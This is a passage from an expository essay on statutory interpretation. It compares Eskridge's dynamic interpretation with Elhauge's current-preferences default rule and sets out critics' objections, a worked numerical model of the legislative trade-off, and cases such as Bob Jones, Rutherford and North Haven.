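Correia, who had been chief counsel of a Senate subcommittee, objects that public values have never won a majority vote. They also often conflict, so judges must decide how much weight to give each one. In *Weber*, for example, a judge could appeal to either of two public values, equal treatment of individuals or the need to undo past exclusion.

If a statute's meaning remains unclear after a thorough search, Correia would still let courts use values from outside it, but only values that a majoritarian process has approved and that therefore have a claim to be law. A court could use the 1976 statute on social clubs, but not a judge's sense that most decent people now oppose segregation, even if she were right. This restriction brings Correia closer to Elhauge than to Eskridge, although a value found in one statute may not show how the legislature would resolve a dispute under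 another.

### What changes regardless of method

In his 1994 book *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation*, which shares its title with the earlier article, Eskridge makes one claim about how interpreters behave and another about how they should behave. The first is that readings change over time, whatever method judges say they use. New political alignments form, and new judges and officials bring different beliefs to the same words. Michell (1996), in *Just Do It! Eskridge's Critical Pragmatic Theory of Statutory Interpretation*, explains that a reading is dynamic in this sense if the enacting legislature would not necessarily have approved it.

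The book's main historical example is the labor injunction, a court order to stop a strike or a boycott. Eskridge studies federal cases from the end of the Civil War to the start of the New Deal in the 1930s. In 1914 Congress passed a law that union leaders expected to end most of these orders. The Supreme Court read it narrowly in 1921, and the orders continued until Congress passed a stronger law in 1932. The narrow reading probably owed at least as much to the justices' view of unions as to anything Congress had done. So even if interpretation changes over time, it may not change in the direction the current legislature wants.

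Eskridge and Frickey describe law as an equilibrium among Congress, the president, the agencies and the courts, each of which considers how the others will respond before it acts. They expect the Supreme Court to enforce legislative deals in the short term and to reflect new political balances over time. They also expect the Court to defer to agencies in most cases, because an agency's position is the most reliable sign of where the equilibrium lies.

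Eskridge calls a reading of a statute stable if no other branch will overturn it. In that sense, Title VII's rule against unintentional discrimination was stable from 1971 to 1989. New justices then cut it back, and Congress restored it in 1991. Eskridge and Frickey remark that a lawyer in 1964 could not have predicted any of this. By 1990 a lawyer could have predicted the restoration, but only by studying the relations among the Court, Congress and the president.

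They describe a similar case, *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), in which the Court limited the remedies available for racial discrimination at work. Sixty-six senators, 118 members of the House and forty-seven states had signed briefs supporting the losing side. Congress overrode this decision too, in 1991. But 118 members is little more than a quarter of the House, so a judge who read the briefs in 1989 would have learned a good deal about opinion in Congress without learning whether a bill could pass.

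Stability is also weak evidence of what a legislature prefers. The 1991 Act did not make clear whether its new remedies applied to older cases, and the Court held in 1994 that they did not. Eskridge and Frickey think this reading was stable because neither Congress nor the president wanted to reopen the subject after an exhausting fight. We can't infer that Congress would have voted for the reading just because it left it in place.

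This limits what a court can learn from the threat of an override. Eskridge has counted many overrides, and a judge who cares about the effect of her decisions has reason to avoid readings that Congress would promptly undo. But suppose a court could close the mill's pond, limit how much it leaks, or leave it alone, and Congress would override only a decision to leave it alone. The current legislature has then ruled out one reading, but the judge must choose between the other two on some other ground.

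### Readings that a majority would reject

The book's second claim is about that other ground. Michell explains that Eskridge tests his theory against several schools of political and legal thought, including the idea of a social contract, and finds some support in each. Eskridge settles on an approach he calls *critical pragmatism*, which he sketches but does not fully develop. In passages that Elhauge quotes, an interpreter using this approach considers whether a reading would unsettle existing practice, reasonably accommodate a diversity of interests, and respond to social needs and public values.

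The current legislature can be relevant to all of these questions. Its recent statutes are part of existing practice, for instance, and its members speak for many of the interests at stake. But none of the questions is about what could now become law. Eskridge goes further and writes that interpretations "should often be counter- or nonmajoritarian", and he would lean toward a minority group that the political process has marginalized.

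In another version of the mill example, tourism never replaced paper, and both the Congress of 1970 and today's Congress would let the mill keep its pond. The people most exposed to the mill's waste are migrant workers who eat fish they catch in the lake. They are not citizens and cannot vote. Elhauge's judge would rule for the mill whichever Congress's preferences she followed, but Eskridge's judge could treat the workers' exclusion from politics as a reason to rule against it.

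Judges and scholars have long used a similar argument to justify striking down laws under the Constitution. It looks more modest when applied to statutes, because the legislature can reverse the result by ordinary legislation. Michell notes that this power to override is central to Eskridge's account of what makes statutory interpretation distinctive. To override a reading that protects the workers, Congress would in effect have to say openly that their exposure is acceptable. But Congress often leaves such readings in place for decades, so this one could last without anyone in Congress having approved it.

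Eskridge and Frickey believe that a Supreme Court damages democracy and the rule of law if it makes policy at every opportunity, but also if it never confronts a flawed national consensus. A judge whose only job was to follow the current legislature could not properly confront such a consensus in a statutory case.

Eskridge later gave lasting public acceptance a larger role. Eskridge and Ferejohn (2001) use the term *super-statutes* for laws that are meant to establish a new framework for public policy and that take hold in public culture over time. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 is one of their main examples, and they think courts should read such laws broadly. Decades of acceptance can give a law more authority than it had when it passed, but that acceptance doesn't show how the present Congress would resolve a particular ambiguity in it.

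### Where Elhauge disagrees

Elhauge groups Eskridge with three other scholars who would let statutory interpretation respond to political change. Guido Calabresi worried that American law was filling up with old statutes that no longer had majority support but legislatures were too slow to repeal. He proposed that courts treat these statutes somewhat like outdated precedents, which they can revise or overrule. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a judge should act as the legislature's partner and develop a statute in the best way, relying in part on her own political convictions. Cass Sunstein would have courts use substantive norms to interpret statutes and sometimes change a reading that no longer fits widely held social norms.

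Elhauge identifies four differences between their views and his own. The first is what counts as a current preference. Elhauge counts only preferences that could be enacted, while the others also look to public opinion or social values. Calabresi comes closest to Elhauge. He would let a court discard an old rule that could not pass today, but he would not require evidence that the court's new rule could pass. Eskridge sometimes looks to what a majority wants even when an organized minority could block it in Congress. So if most voters opposed the mill's pond but the president would veto a ban, a judge following Eskridge could still give the voters' view some weight.

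The second difference is that even public opinion doesn't bind the judge on these theories. Dworkin would have her consider it only when she believes the case raises no question of principle. He thought saving a species from extinction raised no such question, and Elhauge cites this to show how contestable the line is, since many environmentalists would disagree. Eskridge would let a judge side with the majority against a powerful interest group, but also with a marginalized group against the majority. To choose between these corrections, she must decide how much influence each group should have had.

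Elhauge takes this last point from the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, and it seems right for most groups. There is no neutral way to say whether paper mills have too much or too little influence in Congress. The point is less convincing for the migrant workers, who have no vote, because a judge can recognize their exclusion without a precise theory of fair influence. Still, she would need a further reason to conclude that an unclear statute about lakes should be read to make up for that exclusion.

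The third difference is that Elhauge lets a judge consult current preferences only after ordinary interpretation has failed, while the other scholars, as he reads them, would sometimes let current values change a clear meaning. On this point he agrees with those who say that only the enacting coalition made law, and he adds that the current legislature's wishes are harder to know. Farber (1989) took a similar middle position in *Statutory Interpretation and Legislative Supremacy*, where judges may consider changes in public opinion when reading an ambiguous statute but may not use them to override what a statute directs.

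This contrast is limited, because Eskridge's 1987 article gives a clear text priority in the normal case, and much of his theory would apply to the same unclear statutes as Elhauge's. The two theories differ in cases like *Bob Jones*. If the words of the exemption clearly covered the university, Elhauge's rule would not apply and the university would win, however many later laws condemned racial discrimination, but Eskridge could treat those laws as a reason to depart from the words.

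The last difference is in the justification. The other scholars think important current values should prevail when they conflict with the enacting legislature's preferences. Elhauge bases his rule on what the enacting legislature would want, so he can present a judge who follows the current legislature as a faithful agent of the enacting one. Eskridge doesn't need this argument because he doesn't accept that the judge is only an agent.

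### Judges' preferences and vanished majorities

D'Amato complained that dynamic interpretation deprives people of notice, but most of the criticism at a 2002 symposium on Eskridge's work concerned the power this approach gives judges. Brudney, in *Statutory Interpretation as Diplomacy*, thinks Eskridge accurately describes what courts often do, but objects that courts help create the changes they then respond to. A judge who reads a statute in light of later legal developments often relies on earlier decisions by other judges. Because Congress responds slowly and often with difficulty, statutes gradually move toward the judiciary's policy preferences. Brudney illustrates this with Supreme Court decisions on federal workplace laws.

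Suppose courts narrow several environmental statutes over twenty years, and a judge then cites this trend as a reason to read the Lakes Act narrowly. The evolution she relies on is mostly the work of other judges. This objection applies less to *Bob Jones*, because although the national policy against segregated schools began largely with a Supreme Court decision, Congress had supported it in several statutes by 1983. Brudney's argument suggests that a court should give less weight to later developments when no elected body took part in them.

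Bell (2002), in *Hypnotized by images of the past*, responds to the objection that unelected judges should not revise the work of elected legislators. He agrees that courts are not majoritarian but points out that old statutes often aren't either. A statute's words may cover a situation that no legislator considered, so no majority ever chose the result. Or the majority behind a statute may have disappeared while the statute survives, because repeal takes time and needs more than a bare majority. A judge who wants to be a faithful agent must therefore ask which legislature she serves. Bell sees no reason to give the enacting legislature greater loyalty just because it put its statute in writing.

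This answers the claim that a judge respects majorities simply by following the enactors, but it does not show that a majority supports the judge's new reading. The Lakes Act as the Congress of 1970 understood it might no longer have majority support, while today's legislators are split among several replacements, none of which could pass.

Bell's suggestions are more cautious than Eskridge's theory. He notes that a legislature that leaves one statute alone for decades will probably pass others in the meantime. Courts already have ways to settle conflicts between older and newer statutes, and they can also draw principles from a newer statute to interpret an older one. If Congress passed a law in 2010 that counted slow seepage into drinking wells as a discharge, a court could use that law to interpret the Lakes Act. The court would then be updating the old statute based on a law that a later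 Congress enacted.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule accepts that Eskridge refuted the idea that logic or principle requires interpreters to stick to text or original intent. But he argues in *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation and the Institutional Turn* that a strict method might still be justified by its results. If judges are bad at assessing social change, for example, they might make fewer mistakes by keeping to the words, even if a perfect judge would do better by looking further. Testing this claim mainly requires evidence about how courts and legislatures perform, which Eskridge's theoretical arguments do not provide. *Dynamic Statutory Interpretation in the Administrative State* offers Eskridge more support. It argues that agencies must adapt as they make rules and enforce statutes, and that their experience reveals something general about government.

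In his reply, *The Dynamic Theorization of Statutory Interpretation*, Eskridge repeats that judges, and especially agencies, will interpret statutes dynamically whatever method they use. But he thinks they can still be criticized for how they do it, and he accuses the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Rehnquist of being too dynamic. He objects when the Court rewrites texts that embody recent compromises, especially at the expense of the wider public interest, and when it rejects an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. He also objects to unreasonable "plain meanings" that rest on controversial canons the Court itself created.

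Eskridge thus shares some of Brudney's concern about judicial power. His protection of recent compromises is consistent with the 1987 article, which gave history the most weight when a statute was new. But his standard for criticizing the Court still includes the public interest and the reasonableness of a result, and judges with different politics will disagree about both. He suggests that scholars study how legislators could draft statutes to allow more or less dynamic interpretation. An enacting legislature that knew how to do this could decide how much to leave to later interpreters.

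## Why would an enacting legislature want courts to follow its successors?

Every enacting legislature is also the current legislature while it sits. While the Congress of 1970 was writing the Lakes Act, courts were deciding cases under statutes from 1890, 1914 and 1935, and members of Congress cared how those cases came out. For this reason, Elhauge thinks a legislature would trade some influence over its own statutes after it leaves office for more influence, while in office, over the statutes of earlier legislatures.

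If he is right, the Congress of 1970 would have chosen the rule that leads a judge to close the mill's pond because a ban could pass today, even though it would have disliked that result.

### One rule for every unclear statute

Elhauge concedes that a legislature asked only about its own statutes would tell courts to follow its preferences forever. But courts need a rule for all unclear statutes, old and new, so he asks which general rule the legislature would pick. The choice is between the *enactor-preferences default rule*, which looks to the legislature that passed each statute, and the *current-preferences default rule*, which looks to the one now in office where official acts reliably show what it would enact.

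Elhauge gives the example of the legislature of 2000. Under the enactor-preferences rule, courts in 2100 would fill the gaps in its statutes as its members would have wished, but courts in 2000 would fill the gaps in a statute of 1900 as the legislature of 1900 would have wished. Under the current-preferences rule, the members lose their influence in 2100 but gain influence in 2000 over every older statute that comes to court. They also keep control of their own statutes for as long as political preferences stay the same, as Garrett (2009) explains in *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules*, her review of Elhauge's book.

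Elhauge argues that earlier models of courts and legislatures reached other conclusions because they considered only how a legislature's own statutes would fare in the future. For example, the political scientists John Ferejohn and Barry Weingast imagined a judge who acts as a shrewd agent of the enacting legislature. This judge works out which readings the current legislature would leave in place and picks the one closest to what the enactors wanted. Suppose today's Congress would override a ruling that left the mill's pond alone, but would not bother to override one that let the mill keep the pond if it added a lining. Ferejohn and Weingast's judge would order the lining, while Elhauge's would close the pond if official acts showed that Congress would now enact a ban.

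### How well can courts tell what each legislature wanted?

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how accurately courts can estimate each legislature's preferences and how much a legislature cares about results in its own time compared with later ones. Elhauge separates these two factors by considering four situations.

It is fairly common for a court to be able to tell what could pass now but have no reliable way to estimate what the enactors would have wanted, because disputes often raise issues that nobody considered at the time or that people discussed without leaving a record. In that situation, a legislature gives up nothing by accepting the current-preferences rule. Future courts couldn't follow its preferences anyway, while courts in its own day can follow its preferences on older statutes. This holds even if the legislature cares more about the future than the present. Elhauge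 thinks it is more common for courts to be able to estimate both sets of preferences, but the current ones more accurately. A legislature would then want the enactor-preferences rule only if it cared enough about later results to outweigh the lost accuracy.

When courts can estimate enacting and current preferences equally well, the answer depends on whether the legislature cares more about present or future results. Elhauge expects it to care more about present results, because the people whose preferences it represents have to live with them. Few of the voters of 2000 will be alive in 2100. Even over twenty years, some will change their minds, as a mill worker might after buying a lakeside inn. He adds that at any time many more older statutes than new ones are in dispute, and that the older ones affect a wider range of subjects. He concludes that every polity would prefer the current-preferences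 rule.

Elhauge's reasoning about time fits some laws better than others. Members of Congress who vote to clean up a lake or create a national park may care as much about its condition in fifty years as about its condition next summer. Elhauge gives plausible reasons why legislatures would discount the future, but he doesn't measure how much they do.

Finally, courts may find it easier to estimate the enacting legislature's preferences than the current one's. The enacting legislature debated the subject and built a coalition around it, while today's Congress may never have mentioned ponds. A legislature gains little when a court guesses its preferences wrongly. So Elhauge thinks a legislature would want courts to follow its predecessors' preferences on older statutes unless the courts had reliable evidence of its own.

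Elhauge makes an allowance for old statutes, because a legislature may hardly care what happens a century later. He considers it unworkable in practice for courts to weigh the accuracy of their estimates against the statute's age in every case. He would have them generally ask for reliable official evidence of current preferences, and be somewhat less demanding when the statute is very old or its enactors' preferences are obscure.

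### Testing the trade with numbers

Elhauge does not put numbers on this trade, so the model and figures below are not his. Suppose courts will decide *N* unclear points in older statutes while a legislature is in office, and *M* unclear points in that legislature's own statutes after it leaves. The legislature values a later result at a fraction *d* of a present one. A court matches the legislature's preferences with probability *p* when it tries to follow them, and with probability *b*, by luck or because the two legislatures agree, when it tries to follow another legislature's.

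If the legislature accepts the current-preferences rule, it gains *N*(*p* − *b*) matches on older statutes. It loses *M*(*p* − *b*) later matches on its own statutes, but it values these at only *dM*(*p* − *b*). If *p* is 0.8, *b* is 0.5, *d* is 0.6, and *N* and *M* are both 100, the gain is 100 × 0.3 = 30 and the loss is 0.6 × 100 × 0.3 = 18, so the legislature should accept the rule.

A founding legislature should not want courts to follow its successors. The first Congress, which met in 1789, had almost no older federal statutes to influence. If *N* is 20 and *M* is still 100, the gain is 6 and the loss is 18. Elhauge's claim that every polity would prefer the current-preferences rule is therefore too strong.

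The model also helps to test his claim that older statutes are more numerous. He compares all the older statutes that courts interpret in 2000 with the statutes passed in 2000. Garrett accepts a similar comparison, agreeing that courts interpret many more laws in any two-year period than Congress enacts. But the fair comparison is between decisions rather than statutes, because courts may interpret a statute passed in 2000 many times over the next century, and the legislature that passed it gives up influence over all those decisions.

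Suppose each Congress leaves 100 unclear points, and courts decide ten of them in each of the next ten terms. After ten terms, the courts in each term decide ten points from each of the previous ten Congresses, or 100 in all. So if statutes accumulate steadily, *N* equals *M*, and the greater number of older statutes gives the legislature no reason to prefer either rule. The more a legislature passes compared with others, the more it has to lose from the current-preferences rule.

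When *N* and *M* are equal, the case for the current-preferences rule depends on discounting and accuracy. If courts estimate both legislatures' preferences equally well, *p* − *b* cancels from both sides, and the enacting legislature prefers the rule whenever *d* is less than 1, meaning that it values later results less than present ones.

The answer can change if courts identify one legislature's preferences more accurately than the other's. If courts have no idea what past legislatures wanted, they will match those preferences only half the time, so the legislature gains 30 from the trade and loses nothing. If courts match past preferences 80 percent of the time but current ones only 60 percent, the legislature gains 10 and loses 18. At that 80 percent rate, courts must match current preferences more than 68 percent of the time for the trade to be worthwhile. If the legislature values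 later results at only a tenth of present ones, anything above 53 percent is enough. This supports Elhauge's willingness to accept weaker evidence of current preferences when a statute is very old.

### Do legislators care most about their own statutes?

The model treats every decision as equally important, but Garrett doubts that legislators do. Members of Congress compete for seats on committees that handle subjects they care about. They spend much more time drafting bills than overseeing old laws, and they may have no informed opinion about a statute they have never considered amending. If *N* and *M* are equal and *d* is 0.6, the legislature would prefer the enactor-preferences rule if it cared over roughly 1.7 times as much about a point in its own statutes as about one in an older statute, and it isn't hard to imagine legislators who do.

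Elhauge replies that passing a law shows that a legislature wants to change existing law, not that it cares more about that subject than about others. When he was writing in 2002, Congress was focusing on accounting fraud more than on any other subject. That doesn't show that Americans cared more about accounting law than about civil rights or the environment, where earlier statutes might already have given them much of what they wanted.

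He also distinguishes an interest in a statute from an interest in its unclear points. Legislators usually leave a point unclear because they did not foresee it, could not agree on it, or did not think it worth the time. If they had cared and agreed, they could have written a clear provision, and the default rule wouldn't apply. If the subject still arouses strong feelings decades later, the legislature of that time will probably override any reading it dislikes, whichever rule the court used.

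Elhauge tests his argument on the civil rights and voting acts of the 1960s, since few legislatures have cared more about their own work. He argues that even the Congress that passed them would have let courts follow its successors' preferences on those acts in exchange for having courts follow its own preferences on older laws. Race relations in the 1960s also depended on how courts read civil rights statutes from the Civil War era and older laws about taxes (such as the exemption at issue in *Bob Jones*), schools, health care, government contracts and crime. That Congress also cared about banking, antitrust and many other subjects. Elhauge adds that the civil rights acts may not need a default rule at all, because their broad terms can be read as leaving courts to develop the law.

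Garrett thinks he overestimates how easily legislators can write clearly. They may draft a compromise in a hurry on the chamber floor, or use words that seem clear to them but not to a judge who doesn't know the background. Sometimes they leave a provision vague precisely because it is important and they can't agree on anything more exact. They expect to keep arguing over it before agencies and courts, but probably don't mean to let a later Congress influence the outcome without passing a law. Garrett's example is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which did not settle whether its new remedies applied to older cases.

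Droske's *Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction* (2008) makes a similar objection with an example from the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act's main supporters won over moderates by assuring them that agencies could keep existing procedures that served other environmental laws. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), a federal appeals court interpreted the word "appropriate" in the Act and held that agencies must adopt new procedures. The vague word had left open a point that the moderates cared a great deal about. Droske takes this history from Daniel Rodriguez and Barry Weingast, who have studied how courts undid compromises of that period.

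If the two sides in 1991 could not agree about older cases, Congress had no enactable preference on the question for a later court to follow under either rule, so it would have lost nothing on that point by accepting the trade. This is Elhauge's own answer to deliberate ambiguity, and it seems sound. But it doesn't work for the environmental statute, because the moderates had a definite understanding and would lose it if a court followed a later Congress with different preferences.

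Droske suggests applying the current-preferences rule only when courts cannot readily tell what the enacting legislature wanted. The environmental moderates would then keep their compromise. Where the rule still applied, the enacting legislature would have little influence to lose, so Elhauge's argument would not depend on how much legislators care about their own statutes. But the limit would give up his more ambitious claim, that a legislature would want courts to follow its successors' preferences even when the courts know its own.

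Garrett also disputes Elhauge's claim that important subjects tend to have satisfactory laws already, pointing out that a new majority in Congress is unlikely to think so. But her point partly supports his case, because a majority that dislikes the laws it has inherited has more reason to want influence over how courts read them.

### Campaign issues, lasting bargains and overrides

Elhauge doubts that politicians would rather have courts make unpopular decisions so that they can run against them, because the public rarely notices such decisions. He cites a study in which fewer than 2 percent of the Supreme Court's statutory decisions attracted enough attention for anyone to conduct a poll about them. He also cites research suggesting that voters judge politicians by how well things have gone recently, in which case unwelcome decisions would hurt the people in office. Even if a politician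 wanted a bad ruling, Elhauge would not count that wish as an enactable preference. He compares her to a corrupt company director, whose employees have no duty to help with the corruption.

This last reply depends on Elhauge's view that judges ultimately serve the polity, meaning the public as represented through the lawmaking process. Garrett objects that legislatures pass laws, and that legislators who like the idea of judges as agents probably think of them as their own agents. Elhauge can fairly ignore a wish that no legislator could defend in public. But his claim that legislators would choose his rule becomes less meaningful as he sets aside more of what they actually want.

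Another objection is that legislators want their statutes to last because, as Landes and Posner argued, interest groups will offer more for durable laws. Elhauge replies that when a statute is unclear on a point, no group has yet secured a particular answer. If groups expected later legislatures to influence unclear points, they would have a reason to offer more for clear wording. Politicians might get less for new laws, but they could get more for official acts that affect how courts read older ones. This last point again relies on older statutes being more numerous, so it has the same weakness as before. Elhauge also sees no reason why judges should help politicians get more from interest groups.

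Legislators may want durability for the better reason that it makes compromise possible. Droske describes Rodriguez and Weingast's model of a legislature with seven members, arranged from left to right. The five on the left support a moderate bill, which is enough to overcome a filibuster (the Senate tactic of delaying a vote indefinitely). But if the fifth member expects courts to move the law further left after it passes, she votes against it. The four remaining supporters can't end the filibuster, so the bill fails.

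Droske grants that Elhauge's rule is less threatening to such a member than other dynamic theories, since a court would shift the law only after the legislature had shifted. But the member might still worry about how courts will estimate what later legislatures want. Legislators often vote for a bill even though they would have rejected one of its provisions on its own. A court that treats that provision as evidence of what could pass by itself gives the moderates too little weight. A legislature that depends on compromise therefore has some reason to prefer the enactor-preferences rule, even if its members care more about the present than the future.

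Elhauge argues that a legislature needs influence over how courts read older statutes, even though it can override any reading it dislikes. Passing a law takes time and effort, so the legislature will put up with many unwelcome readings, at least for a while. Future legislatures can override readings too, which limits how much the enactor-preferences rule would protect today's legislature in the future. The choice between the rules matters mainly when neither today's legislature nor a future one is likely to act soon.

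Droske thinks this admission undermines the argument. Elhauge promises a legislature influence over all the statutes that courts interpret while it is in office, but his rule gives it that influence only on matters where it probably won't act. Garrett makes a similar point about evidence. Elhauge's rule applies only when an agency ruling or a later statute shows what could now pass, and she thinks Congress rarely takes the kind of action he has in mind.

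These limits reduce both what the legislature gains and what it gives up. If courts have the necessary evidence for only half the unclear points, the legislature influences half as many older statutes while it sits. It also later loses influence over half as many unclear points in its own statutes, because future courts will fall back on its preferences for the rest. In the model, the gain falls from 30 to 15 and the loss from 18 to 9. On those numbers the legislature should still accept the trade, but it might reasonably decide that the smaller net benefit is not worth the risk of judges misreading current politics or passing off their own preferences as the legislature's.

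### Why can't a legislature have it both ways?

Elhauge admits that neither general rule is a legislature's first choice. A legislature would most like courts to apply its preferences to older statutes while it is in office, and to keep applying them to its own statutes after it leaves. It might require this in an interpretive statute, a law on how courts should read other laws. Elhauge thinks it should not be free to do so, because it would be taking power from earlier and later legislatures.

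His argument is partly about fairness, but he also claims that legislatures would be worse off if they all behaved this way. To see how in the model, suppose every legislature passes a one-sided statute and needs half its term to replace the one it inherited. Until then, courts follow its predecessor on older statutes. After it leaves office, its own statute protects its preferences only until halfway through the next term, by which time courts have decided five of the statute's 100 unclear points. This table gives the expected number of decisions that match a legislature's preferences, with later decisions discounted as before.

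| Arrangement | Older statutes, decided during its term | Its own statutes, decided later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-preferences rule for all | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Enactor-preferences rule for all | 50 | 48 | 98 |
| One legislature favors itself and no other does | 80 | 48 | 128 |
| Every legislature favors itself | 65 | 31 | 96 |

Any one legislature can raise its total from 110 to 128 by favoring itself. If they all do this, each gets 96, less than under either general rule. Elhauge calls this a *trans-temporal collective action problem*, meaning that legislatures at different times would all benefit from restraint, but each has an incentive to favor itself. They cannot meet to agree on restraint, so he thinks a constitution should enforce it.

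The legal scholar Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, who argued in 2002 that Congress should enact rules of interpretation, thought it was enough that a later Congress could repeal them. Elhauge disagrees. A later Congress may never act, or may lack the votes, and it loses influence while it waits. Most importantly, if one-sided statutes are allowed, a later Congress has little reason to restore a fair rule when it could pass a one-sided statute of its own.

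An interpretive statute can also favor its enactors through its timing. Suppose a governing coalition benefits from the current-preferences rule for years and then, just before it loses power, orders courts to follow enactors' preferences from then on. The new rule treats all statutes alike, but the coalition gets the advantages of both rules. Elhauge cites a similar theory from Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who write together as McNollgast. They argue that the New Deal Congress wanted judges to defer to government agencies while its allies controlled the agencies, but wanted to change that rule once it expected other political forces to take over.

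Elhauge thinks courts should read one-sided interpretive statutes narrowly, and that such statutes are probably unconstitutional because one Congress can't bind the next. A legislature could still avoid the current-preferences rule for a particular statute by writing that statute clearly. He thinks a country that wants to abandon the rule for all statutes should amend its constitution.

Alexander and Prakash (2003), in *Mother may I?*, also deny that Congress can bind people who interpret future statutes, but for a different reason. They imagine a woman who announces that her words mean nothing unless she first says "I am talking to you." Later she collapses in pain and begs someone to call a doctor, without using the phrase. Anyone who ignored her would be following her old rule instead of what she now means. Likewise, they argue, if a future Congress clearly uses "marriage" to include same-sex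 couples, an earlier statute defining the word more narrowly can't change what that Congress meant. They would let Congress offer guidelines about what its successors are likely to mean, but not binding rules. Their argument is weaker against a rule that applies only after courts have tried and failed to find a statute's meaning, since such a rule doesn't replace anything the later Congress said.

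### Would real legislatures agree to the trade?

Garrett thinks the ban on one-sided statutes changes the nature of Elhauge's argument. Elhauge began by describing what an enacting legislature would want. But the legislature would want to favor itself, so a rule that stops it needs a moral or constitutional justification. Elhauge can say that a legislature would choose the current-preferences rule if it had to treat all legislatures alike. That may be a good reason to adopt the rule, but the judge is then the agent of a hypothetical legislature that accepts a restriction real legislatures would prefer to avoid.

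Legislative practice gives Elhauge little support. According to Garrett, no legislature has written a current-preferences default rule into its code of interpretation. Elhauge reports that 80 percent of state legislatures tell courts, explicitly or implicitly, to consider the enactors' intent and legislative history. These instructions fit the enactor-preferences rule better, although he could reply that courts would still use such evidence whenever current preferences were unclear.

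Congress has mostly written interpretive rules for particular statutes. Jarrod Shobe, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, searched the US Code by computer for such rules enacted since 1946, then checked and classified the results by hand. He found that Congress has increasingly enacted them, one statute at a time. This fits Garrett's view that legislators care most about their own laws. It doesn't refute Elhauge, because he allows a legislature to give clear instructions about its own statute, and a legislature can do that whichever default rule it prefers.

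Elhauge argues in his book that Congress has not adopted a more substantial code because it is fairly happy with what courts already do. But he generally treats a legislature's failure to act as weak evidence of what it wants, and here Congress may have had other priorities.

The trade may also fail to justify a decision against the mill today. The Congress of 1970 was supposed to give up influence over the Lakes Act in exchange for influence over older statutes during its own term. If the courts of 1970 were following the enactors of those older statutes instead, that Congress gained nothing in the model, and adopting the rule now would only impose the loss. Elhauge can answer that courts have largely followed the current-preferences rule all along, even though judges describe their work differently. His claim that the judge is the 1970 Congress's faithful agent therefore depends on what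 courts were actually doing in 1970.

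## How would a court apply the current-preferences rule?

In his book, Elhauge makes the current-preferences rule one step in a procedure of five:

1. Use ordinary interpretation, and if the statute has a clear meaning, apply it.
2. If it doesn't, look for official action that reliably shows what the current legislature would enact, and follow that.
3. Failing that, estimate what the enacting legislature would have enacted.
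4. If both legislatures' preferences are very uncertain, consider a reading that is likely to provoke the legislature into stating what it wants.
5. If that wouldn't work either, fall back on supplementary rules, such as leaving the matter to state law.

Suppose the judge in the mill's case finds the word "into" unclear. Last year the federal environmental agency held public hearings and issued a rule that treats seepage as a discharge. She orders the pond closed at the second step, without consulting the committee reports of 1970. If the agency had issued no rule and Congress had passed no relevant law since, she would turn to those reports.

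The outcome depends heavily on what the judge reads during the first step. Many judges consult committee reports and floor debates to decide whether a statute is clear, while Elhauge gives this material its main role at the third step. Garrett points out that Elhauge leaves this conflict unresolved because he wants his rules to work with any theory of meaning. One judge might read the debates first, find the promises made to members from mill towns, and conclude that the Act clearly spares the ponds. Another might start with only the text and a dictionary, find the Act unclear, and go straight to the agency's new rule. Both would be following Elhauge's procedure, but the mill would win only before the first judge.

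### Why clear meaning is never updated

Elhauge places five limits on the current-preferences rule, and the most important is that courts may not update a statute's clear meaning. Yet his argument for the rule seems to support doing so, because if the Congress of 1970 would have liked to influence unclear points in older statutes, it would presumably have liked to influence the clear ones as well.

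His best reason is that clear wording lets a legislature opt out of the rule. Suppose the Lakes Act had banned discharges of more than ten gallons a day. Congress could have written "an unreasonable amount" and left courts to adjust the limit over time. By choosing a number, it accepted that the limit would sometimes be too strict or too lax, because it feared judges' mistakes more. If courts could revise the number whenever political preferences changed, no legislature could make that choice.

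Elhauge adds that updating a clear provision would introduce a new kind of error, because the judge would replace a definite decision with her estimate of what a different Congress might decide. When the provision is unclear, she has to estimate some legislature's preferences anyway. Updating a clear provision would also deprive people of the notice a clear rule gives them.

For these reasons, a court would need a workable way to tell clear provisions from unclear ones. Elhauge suggests that a provision has a fixed meaning if its language is precise and the legislature either considered the case or would have had it in mind because it is common. Garrett replies that precise wording and clear wording aren't the same. For example, Congress might regulate every pollutant with certain dangerous properties, without naming any, so that the list can grow as scientists learn more. It might still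 be quite firm about the properties. A judge who treated that general language as a reason to consult later political preferences would misread it.

The rule matters only where neither legislature is likely to settle the point by statute. A court applying it follows only preferences that could be enacted. A legislature may opt out of the rule, but it may not favor its own preferences over those of its successors. If the parties in the legislature are deadlocked, the judge follows the most recent preferences that were strong enough to produce a statute.

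Finally, some official act must record the current preference. Without this requirement, the meaning of the Lakes Act could change with every election or poll, and neither the mill nor its neighbors could plan. Judges would also have more opportunity to mistake their own politics for those of Congress, or to knowingly present them as such.

### Later statutes and silence

Elhauge accepts as evidence of current preferences both later statutes that reveal what could pass, even though they don't amend the disputed provision, and agency decisions that interpret it. A later statute on a related subject is the simplest evidence. In *Bob Jones*, for example, the 1976 law on discriminatory social clubs showed that Congress was willing to withhold tax exemptions because of racial discrimination.

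Congress's preferences are harder to infer when it amends a statute but leaves a well-known interpretation alone. *United States v. Rutherford* (1979) concerned Laetrile, a supposed cancer treatment. Federal law required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe and effective. Terminally ill patients argued that these requirements made no sense for people who were going to die anyway, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Food and Drug Administration had never recognized an exception for the dying, and Congress had amended the law without creating one. The Court reasoned that an interpretation is presumably correct once it has been "fully brought to the attention of the public and the Congress" and Congress has amended other parts of the statute without changing it.

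The Court applied the same reasoning in *North Haven Board of Education v. Bell* (1982). Title IX, a 1972 law, forbids sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. It was unclear whether the law protected employees as well as students. In 1975 federal education authorities issued rules that covered employees and sent them to Congress for review. Members introduced resolutions to disapprove the rules, but none passed, and Congress amended Title IX in other ways the following year. The Court upheld the rules, relying on these events as well as the text and the original debates.

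The Court presented later events as evidence of what Congress had originally meant. That inference is weak, since a legislator in 1976 may not have known what her predecessors meant in 1972. Elhauge's explanation is more natural. Congress's response to an interpretation is some evidence of what the later Congress prefers, so a court that gives it weight is, in effect, following current preferences.

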